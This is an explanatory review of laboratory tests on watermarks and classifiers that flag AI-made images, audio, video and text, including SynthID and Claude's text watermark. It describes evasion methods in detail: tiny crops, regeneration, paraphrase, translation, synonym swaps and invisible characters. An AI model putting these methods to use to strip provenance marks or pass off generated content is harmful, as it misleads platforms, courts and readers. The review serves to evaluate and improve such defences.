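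Message length also matters, because a longer message can tolerate a larger share of wrong bits. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin flips, a detector with a false-match rate of 0.01% can accept at most four errors in a 30-bit message (13%) but about 97 in a 256-bit message (38%). This is why HiDDeN, an early neural scheme with 30 bits, did so badly at strict settings. Its average detection rate was 82% when Abud and colleagues allowed 10% false matches, but 1% when they allowed one in a hundred million. Gowal and colleagues distrust the coin-flip assumption, and Abud and colleagues checked it for one scheme, TrustMark, on 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits failed a statistical test for fair coin flips, but the detection rates hardly changed.

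One watermark can also overwrite another, for example when someone makes a picture with one AI service and edits it with a second. Abud and colleagues found that, for most schemes, applying the same scheme again replaced the first mark. The first mark could survive if the scheme used secret keys and the two services had different keys.

The detailed figures for SynthID come from Google's own tests because it is not among the 32 schemes. Gowal and colleagues applied their 30 basic edits to 10,000 photographs, choosing the strength of each edit at random or setting it to the maximum. They tested SynthID-O, the version for partners, alongside seven published models. Each model had a single threshold, set to give 0.1% false matches on average across the strongest edits. The table shows rounded detection rates for SynthID-O and four of the published models.

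| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp | InvisMark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| Colour | 100% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Text or logo overlaid | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial | 100% | 84% | 67% | 25% | 61% |
| Combinations | 100% | 96% | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| Combinations, strongest | 98% | 56% | 31% | 27% | 7% |

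Across all the edits at random strength, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of pictures, and the next best model, WAM, detected 90.6%. Raters also found fewer visible flaws in SynthID-O's pictures than in those of any other model. The spatial results show that a watermark can survive flips, crops and rotations, at least on average and when its developers have prepared for those edits. But the comparison favours Google, which spent years developing SynthID with this list of edits in mind and ran the other models as their developers had released them. At the time of publication, only trusted testers could use the verification service, so the figures were hard for outsiders to check.

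StegaStamp's results show how much an average depends on the choice of edits. Abud and colleagues rank it as the most robust of the schemes that mark finished pictures, but it detected only a quarter of the pictures in Google's spatial group. Many of their attacks smooth or regenerate the picture, which StegaStamp withstands well, while Google's tests include a large group of simple spatial edits. Both studies also found StegaStamp's mark among the most visible.

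Detecting a watermark is easier than reading its full message. SynthID-O recovered 99.6% of the bits in its 136-bit messages on average, and 89.5% after the strongest combinations of edits. Even if only 1% of bits were wrong, at random, only about a quarter of messages would be read without error. An operator who wants to trace an image to a particular customer therefore has to use some of the 136 bits for error correction.

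### A crop of 0.7%

VINE, a scheme presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, puts its mark in the broad, slowly varying parts of a picture because AI editing tools mainly disturb fine detail. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, tested it on 1,000 pictures at a false-match rate of 0.1%. As VINE's developers intended, the detector still recognised most pictures after regeneration, at least 87.8% for each of the main kinds the paper reports. But when the researchers cropped 0.7% from the edges and resized the pictures to their original dimensions, detection fell from 100% to 6.6%.

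A crop of that size removes a strip only one or two pixels wide from each side of a 512-pixel picture. Pleimling and colleagues attribute the failure to the mark's location, because they found it concentrated along the borders, where it was faintly visible. Cropping and resizing also shifts the remaining pixels slightly, so a loss of synchronisation may have contributed. Blanking out the border without moving the other pixels would show which effect was larger.

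A watermark that survives a severe edit may therefore fail under a mild one. Regeneration changes a picture much more than this crop does, but VINE's developers had designed it to withstand regeneration. Many earlier cropping tests removed about 10% of the picture, and a tester might reasonably have assumed that a smaller crop would be easier to survive. InvisMark has a similar weakness. Abud and colleagues found that it performed well overall but lost bits unusually fast under light JPEG compression.

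### Removal and the traces it leaves

Regenerating or re-rendering a picture can remove its watermark with little visible change, according to Abud and colleagues and to MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn't there* (2026). Attackers also largely won an open watermark-removal contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024.

Regeneration replaces the marked pixels with new ones. In Abud and colleagues' tests, this damaged marks added to finished pictures far more than some marks set in the starting noise, which affect a picture's content as well as its surface. They recommend starting-noise marks wherever regeneration is a serious threat. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes work in which re-rendering defeated both types because their detectors relied on the signal keeping a fixed alignment. Starting-noise marks may therefore have an advantage only when regeneration preserves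 the layout.

Evennou and Kijak (2026), in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, argue that removing a watermark leaves other evidence behind. They propose that a platform check each picture first for a watermark and then, if it finds none, for signs that someone has removed one. They marked 5,000 photographs with two schemes, applied four removal methods, and trained a classifier to tell the results from untouched pictures. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pictures, the classifier caught between 67% and 99.8% of the altered ones, depending on the scheme and the removal method. It flagged only one of 1,000 pictures that came straight from a generator, so it was not simply reacting to AI-made images.

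The classifier did worse at the stricter settings that a large platform would need. With false alarms at 0.1%, it caught between 25% and 82% of pictures whose watermark had been removed, and it did worst on the removal method that altered the pictures least. Evennou and Kijak calculate that a platform receiving a million pictures a day would flag about 1,000 clean ones. If 100 of the million had had a watermark deliberately removed, the classifier would find between 25 and 82 of them, so at least nine flags in ten would be wrong. Evennou and Kijak accept that in mass screening their classifier could only select pictures for a second review, and they consider it better suited to watching a few prominent accounts.

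Detection also depends on whether the classifier has seen the removal method before. When the researchers tested it on a method left out of the training data, detection was still strong for the two methods that damage pictures most, but fell to 13% and 37% for the other two. They warn that an attacker who can query the classifier could learn to evade it, and advise operators to keep it private. Evennou works for IMATAG, which sells watermarking, so he has an interest in showing that removal is risky, although the paper reports these weaknesses openly.

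A more basic limit is that the classifier looks for traces of purpose-built removal or regeneration. Someone who removes a mark by cropping or mirroring a picture leaves only the traces of an ordinary edit, as millions of innocent users do. Evennou and Kijak tested how well their classifier withstands compression, blur, resizing and noise, but not crops or flips. Conversely, an AI tool that sharpens or enlarges family photographs may leave traces much like those of regeneration, even if its user never meant to remove a mark. The classifier can make some deliberate removal riskier, but it doesn't help when everyday geometric edits destroy the mark.

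### Sound and video

In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarks on about 4,200 clips of speech and singing. They used 22 types of edit in three groups: signal-level changes to the file, physical changes from playing a recording aloud and re-recording it, and AI-induced changes from software that re-creates the voice. They tested the signal-level edits at two strengths, a light one that kept the sound quality high and a heavier one that left it acceptable. The table shows how many of the nine watermarks survived some of these edits, by the study's criteria.

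| Edit | Light | Heavier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background noise | 9 | 5 |
| Resampling | 9 | 4 |
| MP3 compression | 6 | 3 |
| Time stretching | 3 | 2 |
| Cutting out sections | 3 | 3 |
| Pitch shifting | 0 | 0 |

As with images, audio watermarks were generally damaged more by edits that put them out of alignment with the decoder than by edits that left them aligned. After a pitch shift that would hardly have bothered listeners, all nine decoders recovered less than 60% of the bits. The schemes that withstood stretching repeat the watermark pattern throughout the recording.

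For the physical tests, the team played recordings through a laptop's speaker and recorded them again at three distances. Timbre and WavMark were still clearly readable at half a metre, but no scheme was reliable at five metres. This is weak evidence about the analogue hole because the team used only five samples per scheme and a few everyday devices.

Voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like another speaker, left only about 50% of the watermark's bits correct in every scheme tested, which is the level of chance. So did speech synthesis that imitated a voice from a marked sample. The one exception was a speech synthesiser trained on recordings marked with Timbre. Its output carried the mark with nearly 100% of the bits correct, even though the words were different, apparently because the synthesiser had learned the mark as part of the voice.

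Wen and colleagues mostly report the share of bits recovered, without a fixed false-match rate, which makes some schemes look more reliable than they are. They call Timbre the most resilient, with 75% to 85% of bits correct after several edits. But they list its message as only ten bits long, and an unmarked recording would match at least eight of those bits by chance about 5% of the time. The same accuracy on RobustDNN's 512 bits would be almost impossible by chance. Their conclusion that no scheme withstands everything still holds, because so many results were at chance level. But schemes that survived an edit may still be unusable on a platform that can tolerate very few false matches.

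They also argue that watermarks are poor long-term protection because nobody can repair a mark once the recording is public. This is true when an edit has destroyed the signal, but a better decoder may still recover a signal that has only been displaced, as with mirrored pictures.

Gowal and colleagues describe research on video and audio watermarks as sparse, and suggest that image methods may carry over. Abud and colleagues compared 32 schemes, four of which can also mark video, but tested them only on still images. In Google's tests, VideoSeal 1.0, which its developers built mainly for video, detected its watermark in 89% of edited still images, 67% of those with spatial edits, and 52% of those with spatial edits at full strength.

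A video decoder can read many frames and average out errors that vary between them, such as those from noise. Averaging does not help when a user mirrors or crops the whole clip, because every frame is then displaced in the same way and produces the same error. Tests on stills also leave out edits to a video's timing, such as changing the speed, dropping frames or adding a title screen, which caused trouble for Facebook's video hash.

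## Laboratory tests of text watermarks

A text watermark influences which words a language model chooses. It survives an edit only if the edit preserves enough of those words, or of something derived from them. Researchers have therefore tested text watermarks mainly against paraphrase and translation.

### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely next words, while "sugary" is not. Readers hardly care which of the likely words appears, so a watermark can use the choice to carry a signal.

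*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list method. Before generating each token, the program hashes the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. It then adds a fixed δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies that token's odds relative to any red token by e^δ. The split changes with the preceding token, so the method does not favour the same words throughout.

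A detector that knows the hash function can rebuild every split from the text alone, without running the language model. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures any excess with the score

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens and g the number of green ones. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that 130 of a text's 200 tokens (65%) are green. Chance predicts 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 4.2. At a threshold of 4, about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would produce a false match.

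Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a stronger mark than this in their test. Their 200-token passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives a z of about 8.4, and the detector found 98.4% of them at the same threshold. The false-match rate holds only if the colours in human writing behave like independent coin flips. Repetition breaks that independence, because if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a text gains a green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

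Since the split depends on the neighbouring word and not on a position in the text, an inserted word affects only itself and the word after it. Swapping a word also affects at most two tokens. A crop, by contrast, can shift every pixel in a picture. For a strict version of the scheme that never uses red tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that changing 200 tokens in a passage of 1,000 would leave a z-score of at least 6.3, even if the editor knew the lists.

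### SynthID-Text and Claude

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermarking method. The program combines a secret key with the four preceding tokens to produce a random seed. It then draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, the seed determines a value of 0 or 1 for every token, and the candidate with the higher value advances. Ties are broken at random. The detector recomputes these values for the tokens in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should score higher.

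A tournament with one round and two candidates shows how the signal arises. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, both candidates will be the same word half the time, and the tournament changes nothing. The rest of the time, the winner has a value of 1 unless both words have a 0, so the chance of a 1 is three in four. The average is therefore 0.625. Across many different contexts, each word still wins half the time, so the mark doesn't have to affect the quality of the writing. In a live test on about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, the share of thumbs-up ratings with and without the mark differed by 0.01%.

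In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The watermark works only when the model samples the next token, so a company can add it to an existing model without retraining, as Raschka explains in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*.

A watermark survives editing better when its seed uses fewer preceding tokens. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out that a changed token spoils the score of every later token whose seed depends on it. Suppose an edit leaves a random 80% of tokens unchanged. With one preceding token in the seed, 64% of tokens (0.8²) are unchanged and still have their original context. With four, only 33% (0.8⁵) are. But a shorter context also makes the watermark easier to copy or remove, because an outsider could learn the lists by noting which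 words follow a given word unusually rarely.

### Passages with little choice

Both methods work only when the model can choose among several plausible tokens. Suppose a green-list mark doubles the odds of green tokens and half the vocabulary is green. When many tokens are equally likely, the model picks a green one two times in three. If only one token fits, the model picks it whatever its colour, so the share of green tokens falls back to the one half expected by chance.

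The same limit applies to the tournament. If the model is 99% sure of the next word and has one alternative, the two candidates differ only about 2% of the time. The average value is then 0.505 instead of 0.625, so the excess over 0.5 is about 25 times smaller. Random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the text's length, so a detector would need over 600 times as many tokens to reach the same confidence.

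Factual statements, code and quotations often leave the model little choice of words. In Anthropic's example, the watermark cannot change the second word of Newton's title *Principia Mathematica* without making the sentence wrong. The company says code generally carries less of the mark than other text, although comments can hold some. When Claude only corrects a person's grammar, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them to detect it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the watermarked passages they missed typically involved text the model had memorised. They missed none of the three-quarters of passages where the model had the most freedom of choice.

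Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word. Text watermarks may therefore weaken as models improve, even if nobody edits the output.

### Paraphrase

A paraphrase usually dilutes the signal without removing it, because it reuses some of the original words and phrases. Suppose that it keeps 30% of the excess in the earlier example. The share of green tokens falls from 65% to 54.5%, and z falls from 4.2 to 1.3, well below the threshold. A longer text can make up for this. With half the vocabulary green, the length at which the average text reaches a z of 4 is

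T = 4/e²,

where e is the excess share of green tokens. An excess of 0.15 requires 178 tokens. After the paraphrase, with an excess of 0.045, the detector needs about 2,000, or roughly 1,500 English words. Even at that length it would miss about half of such texts, since 4 is only the average score.

Krishna, Song and colleagues built a language model that rewrites whole paragraphs and tested it on 300-token passages with a green-list watermark (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). At a false-match rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in every original passage. It found 97.1% after the lightest paraphrase, but only 57.2% after the heaviest, which also reordered the content. By an automatic measure of meaning, 94% of the heavy paraphrases were at least as close to their originals as human paraphrases typically are.

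Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in a follow-up study of longer texts, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length, and offered prizes for the best rewrites. The students weakened the watermark more than software did, but the detector could still find it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

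For paraphrases by software, the study reports an AUC (the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one) above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. These figures look better than those of Krishna and colleagues partly because an AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones too loose to use. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still miss many texts at a strict threshold. The results for long texts are also of little use for product reviews or social media posts, which may be shorter than 800 tokens.

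*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested older and newer watermarks against a more recent paraphraser, using two language models and two collections of text and allowing 1% false matches. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the four combinations of model and collection. The last three watermarks in the table act on whole sentences instead of tokens.

| Watermark | Unedited | Rewritten | Rewritten in new words | Translated and back |
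| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green list | 100% | 56–78% | 27–46% | 54–67% |
| SynthID-Text | 99–100% | 24–44% | 10–25% | 13–53% |
| SemStamp | 95–97% | 29–50% | 17–40% | 55–64% |
| PMark | 96–98% | 24–52% | 28–58% | 45–77% |
| SAMark | 94–99% | 78–93% | 73–90% | 82–88% |

SynthID-Text, the method in commercial use, did worse than the older green list after every edit. Its longer context and gentler effect on the text probably both contribute. A language model that ranked the writing placed SynthID-Text's output above unmarked text and the green list's output below it in all four combinations. Google's choice protects quality but makes the watermark somewhat less robust. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing weakens the mark, but add that paraphrasing usually changes the text significantly.

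*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a study of whether text watermarks could serve as evidence in court, reports a harsher result for SynthID-Text. After a paraphrase, the detector missed the watermark in 58 of the 59 texts where it had previously found it. But it had recognised only 20% of marked texts before any editing, while Huo and colleagues detected at least 99% with the same public toolkit. The setup was evidently working close to its limits, so the result is better evidence about that configuration than about how much signal a paraphrase removes. Courts still have reason for caution, because the detector also flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts, including a standard sentence from typing tests.

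### Translation

Translation into another language removes the excess of green words. In a Turkish translation, the detector computes a new green list for each word from the Turkish word before it. The translator chose those words for their meaning, and the original model's preference for certain English words doesn't affect which of them are green. About half will therefore be green, as in any unmarked Turkish text. A longer text doesn't help, because the required length T = 4/e² grows without limit as the excess e approaches zero. Only names, numbers and other unchanged strings could preserve a trace.

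*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) tested three watermarks on text from two language models and found that translation reduced detection to the level of random guessing. The paper proposes a defence, X-SIR, meant to keep a mark consistent across languages. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* cites a 2025 test of SynthID-Text in which the detection rate was 50% after paraphrase and 23% after translation. The 23% rate does not necessarily mean that a signal remained, because a detector with a loose threshold also flags some unmarked texts.

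Translating a watermarked text into another language and back weakens the watermark less than translating it only once, because the second translation often restores some of the original words. This may be why the green-list watermark in Huo and colleagues' test survived round-trip translation better than paraphrasing.

The translator may also add its own watermark. Claude's translations carry Claude's watermark, even when a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. If one company's model translates text from another company's model, the first company's detector can find a watermark that doesn't show who composed the text. The second company's detector, which uses a different key, will probably find nothing.

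### What Anthropic says survives

Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of Claude's watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. It also says it is debatable whether completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable when a person has reworked every sentence, but less so when software has paraphrased or translated the text, because the ideas, structure and claims still come from Claude.

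Anthropic's support article *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists more cases in which the detector may find nothing, including heavy editing, paraphrase, translation, mixing with other writing, and very short passages. Six older models may also fail to mark text reliably when developers change the settings that control how the model picks words. A detected mark shows only that Claude probably processed the text at some point. The detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

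These limits agree with the laboratory results, but neither document gives a miss rate or a false-match rate. Outsiders have had little chance to measure these rates, because Anthropic offers the detector only in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

### Marking the meaning of sentences

One response to paraphrase is to mark a sentence's meaning instead of its words. SAMark, developed by Huo and colleagues, turns each sentence into an embedding and uses a secret key to choose two directions in the embedding space. Each direction splits the space in two, so together they divide it into four regions. For each response, the program picks a region at random. It then generates up to 64 candidates for each new sentence and selects one in that region, preferably well inside it. The detector infers the region from the majority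 of sentences, then tests whether the sentences cluster there more than chance would explain.

Earlier schemes also marked sentences, but their checks depended on sentence order. SemStamp derives each sentence's region from the previous sentence, so changing or moving one sentence disrupts the check on the next. PMark follows a fixed sequence of regions, so reordering the sentences disrupts its check too. SAMark uses the same region throughout a response, so sentence order doesn't matter. This is probably the main reason SAMark did so much better after a rewrite.

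Sentence-level marking is slow, however. The program generates about 47 tokens for every one it keeps, and takes 0.22 seconds per token, compared with 0.04 for a green list. Each sentence also provides only one or two pieces of evidence, while a token-level mark can draw on 20 or more tokens in the same sentence, so marks in short texts will probably remain hard to detect. The reported tests cover translation into another language and back, but not whether the mark survives in text that stays in the other language.

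### Better detectors and signatures inside the model

As with images, a better detector can help with text that is already in circulation. In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026) point out that the usual z score depends on the number of green tokens in the whole text, regardless of where they are. A paraphrase tends to rewrite some passages heavily and leave others almost intact. Their detector computes a score for each short stretch and looks for places where green tokens cluster. It also paraphrases the text again and measures how much the local scores change, because these scores should be steadier in marked text than in human writing.

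At a 1% false-match rate, this detector found 84% of marked texts after one paraphrase, compared with 42% for the usual score. After eight successive paraphrases, the detector found 64% and the usual score 24%. The detector's accuracy fell when the test paraphraser differed from the one in the training data, but stayed well above chance. The experiments cover only long English prose with a green-list mark, not code, translation or SynthID-Text, so the gains may not carry over to Gemini or Claude.

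In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) watermark text by adding a fixed random pattern to the model's activations, the numbers that its middle layers pass on, while it writes. This slightly alters the text. To check a text, they run it through the same model and look for the pattern's influence on the activations. With the larger models, the method distinguished the outputs of two copies carrying different patterns with over 98% accuracy, and it withstood paraphrase better than a green list.

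Only someone with access to the model's internals can run this check, so most outside fact-checkers can't use it on commercial models. The check also performed slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the human texts too, because the paraphrasing software left its own traces in them. The study mostly reports overall accuracy, not how many texts the check misses when false matches are kept very rare, so its results are hard to compare with those of a watermark detector that must screen millions of texts.

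### Matching against a log of outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a provider could log its model's outputs instead of watermarking them. The provider stores each output or a fingerprint of it, then checks a questioned text against the log, much as a platform checks an upload against a list of hashes. A paraphrase keeps the content and some of the vocabulary, so it usually remains closer to its source than to anything else in the log.

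In one test, a search of 15 million logged outputs found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia, with 1% false matches. Searching by shared words worked better than searching by embeddings of meaning, but it would not suit translated text, which shares few words with the original.

The follow-up study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues confirmed that after software paraphrases a text, checking it against a log of the model's output works at least as well as a watermark. The watermark did better when the researchers pasted marked fragments into a longer human text, because the human text makes the whole document less like the logged output, while a watermark detector can search for the stretch with the highest score. Repeated paraphrasing can also defeat a log. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated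 Text Detection* (2023) describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the log's accuracy by 75%, but notes that the rewritten texts may no longer have meant the same thing as the originals.

As with a list of hashes, a longer log produces more false matches, so keeping the false-match rate at 1% requires a stricter threshold. On the Wikipedia-style passages, detection fell from 90.0% with one million entries to 80.4% with 15 million, and a popular service may produce that many outputs within days. Krishna and colleagues consider a 1% rate probably too high for practical use. The search also found less than a quarter of paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens, and did best with 50 or more.

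The log also creates a privacy risk that a watermark avoids, because the provider has to retain material from every conversation, including medical questions and private letters. Even a service that returns only yes or no could let an outsider test whether the model had written a particular sentence for someone. Storage is a smaller obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output in 2023 would have needed about five terabytes a month. No provider can log what people generate with open models on their own computers.

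Proofreading causes another kind of false match. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the commas in an essay, the log will contain a nearly identical copy. A later check of the student's own draft would report a match, even though the student wrote almost every word. Claude's watermark would probably stay below the threshold in the corrected essay, and the student's draft would contain no watermark.

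## Laboratory tests of classifiers

A classifier labels an item using features that correlated with that label in its training examples, so it needs no hash list or watermark. Some of these features have little to do with what the label means. Others are real traces left by an AI system, but re-saving the file once can weaken them.

### How a classifier learns the wrong feature

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 AI-made pictures. A faint trace of the image generator appears in 90% of the AI-made pictures and, by coincidence, in 10% of the photographs. All the photographs are JPEG files, while none of the AI-made pictures has ever been JPEG-compressed. A rule based on the trace would make 200 mistakes, and a rule based on compression would make none. Training favours the rule with fewer mistakes, so the detector learns to recognise JPEG compression. It will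 then accept as a photograph any AI-made picture that someone has saved as a JPEG.

In GenImage, a large collection for training and testing detectors, the photographs are JPEGs, mostly at quality 96 out of 100, while the AI-made pictures are lossless PNGs. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) trained a standard neural network on GenImage and then compressed the AI-made test pictures as JPEGs. Even at quality 95, the network mistook many more of them for photographs.

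That result alone could mean that compression had destroyed a real trace of the generator, so the researchers also compressed photographs from a collection in PNG format. One detector classified 80% of these as photographs before compression, 95% after compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. A photograph has no generator trace to lose, so the detector must have been treating compression itself as a sign of authenticity.

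Differences in picture size also caused errors, because each generator produces pictures of a fixed size while photographs vary. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the AI-made pictures in their training set. When Grommelt and colleagues matched the training photographs to the AI-made pictures in both compression and size, average accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000.

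Later collections have similar faults. Pandey (*Déjà VAE*, 2026) found that every photograph in Chameleon, a test set gathered from the web, is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 AI-made pictures is. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites work in which line breaks alone separated human from AI writing in several sets of scientific text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a text detector's false positives clustered on particular websites, probably because the detector was reacting to page templates.

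Detectors do not always exploit such a clue. The ones Pandey tested resize or crop every picture to a fixed square first, and they lost at most about four points when the width clue was gone. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) deliberately gave real and AI-made training videos different compression formats, and only one of the networks it tested was noticeably affected. But for all ten models in *RobustSora* (2025), the share of AI-made videos caught fell by 5 to 8 points once the researchers erased the generator's watermark. The models had probably learned to recognise the mark, although erasing it also alters nearby pixels, which may explain some of the loss.

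### AI-made images

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that had circulated in 2024. Open-source detectors' AUC, the chance that they score a fake higher than a genuine item, was 45% to 50% lower on this material than on earlier test sets. Newer generators and online sharing both contributed to the drop, and poor tuning made some detectors look worse than they were. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, used better training settings to raise one simple image detector's accuracy by 18 points to 81%, compared with 82% for the best commercial detector.

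Pandey's study examines how ordinary processing affects one real trace that image generators leave in their pictures. Most current generators create a compressed representation of a picture, then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. Compressing and decoding the finished picture again hardly changes it, because the decoder can already produce it. A photograph changes more. At a 5% false positive rate, a detector that measured this change caught 94% to 100% of pictures from four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion when it used each version's exact decoder. With a nearly identical decoder, it caught 7% to 42%.

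The trace is also easy to disturb. Shrinking pictures by a quarter and saving them as JPEGs cut detection from 97% to 78% for one trained version of the method. A mild blur cut it from 88% to 61% for another. A detector that uses more general features of a picture lost at most 8 percentage points under these edits. At the original threshold, the trace-based detectors also flagged 15% to 19% of genuine photographs that had been recompressed, instead of the intended 5%.

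*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares a new detector, CuRe, with four older ones under JPEG compression. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on real pictures and its accuracy on AI-made ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
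| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 64.7% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

GAPL loses 17 points under heavy compression but nothing when pictures are shrunk to half size. DRCT handles moderate compression but loses about 10 points when pictures are shrunk. CuRe performs well under both compression and shrinking, but its developers ran the comparison and tested only one change at a time.

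### AI-made video

Video goes through more processing than still images because each platform re-encodes the clips it receives. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured the compression that six platforms apply and simulated chains of up to 20 reposts. It ran 18 detectors on 10,000 real and AI-made clips. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes.

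To separate the causes, they tested four detectors on the same clips before and after re-encoding. WaveRep, which analyzes fine detail in the frames, had an AUC of 0.93 before re-encoding and fell nearly to 0.5, the level of random guessing, within five re-encodes. Skyra-RL, which uses a vision-language model and produces written explanations, had an AUC of 0.74 on an older test set but 0.63 on the new clips before re-encoding. Re-encoding lowered its AUC by only another 0.06. D3, which measures how the picture changes from frame to frame, stayed near 0.69 throughout.

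D3's stability is of little use to a platform, because at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 1.3% of fakes. *SynthForensics* (2026) similarly found that heavy compression lowered the strongest detectors' scores by 25 to 40 points, but not the scores of detectors that were already close to guessing.

D3's false-positive rate was also 39 points higher on real clips with camera effects such as autofocus hunting or sensor noise than on other real clips. Detectors based on vision-language models had trouble with certain subjects. One caught only a third as many fakes when they showed war, crime, disasters or surveillance footage, where a convincing fake could do particular harm.

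*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports an even lower catch rate. After the paper's full simulation of social-media sharing, seven detectors caught an average of 2.8% of fakes at a 5% false-positive rate, less than the 5% that random guessing would catch. The exact figure is uncertain because each condition had only 150 real videos, so just seven or eight clips determine the threshold.

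The detector in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) did better, keeping an average AUC above 0.92 at the strongest of three compression settings. But that test re-encoded each video only once, while Liu and colleagues used chains of reposts and a strict limit on false positives. The detector may still fail on videos that have been uploaded several times.

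### AI-written text

Many text detectors measure how predictable the words are. They run the text through a language model and compute a score such as

s = (1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gives to each word after the preceding ones. AI systems tend to choose likely words, so their text scores higher than most human writing. Replacing a word of probability 0.2 with a synonym of probability 0.01 lowers its logarithm by about 3. If an editor does this to a fifth of the words, the average falls by 0.6, even before counting the effect on neighbouring words.

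*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) established the standard test of such edits, with over six million AI-written texts and 11 kinds of attack. It found 12 detectors easy to fool. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine detectors on a sample of RAID's texts. The table shows the share of AI text that five of the nine caught, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unedited human text.

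| Detector | Unedited | Paraphrased | Synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% |

Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and Lastde measure how predictable a text is, and replacing words with synonyms made them much less effective. RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier, which learned from labelled examples, declined less, but they had caught little to begin with. Paraphrasing the text with one pass of the program that Krishna and colleagues built in 2023 weakened detection less than synonyms did, apparently because the program leaves a recognisable style of its own. Shill and Nandi note that software designed for evasion still defeats detectors.

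They also edited the human texts, which most earlier tests had left unchanged. Invisible characters, which can enter human writing through formatting, caused one predictability score to flag 98% of human documents. When only the AI texts contained these characters, the score's AUC rose from 0.75 to nearly 1, so the detector appeared to improve. When both the human and AI texts contained them, the AUC fell to 0.58. Binoculars flagged 62% of human documents that contained invisible characters.

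Removing these characters before scoring brought the worst false-positive rate back down to 1%. Converting look-alike letters to standard ones largely restored detection, but a longer conversion table raised false positives on unedited human text for four of the nine detectors. Cleaning the input does not help with synonyms, because they have no standard form to convert back to.

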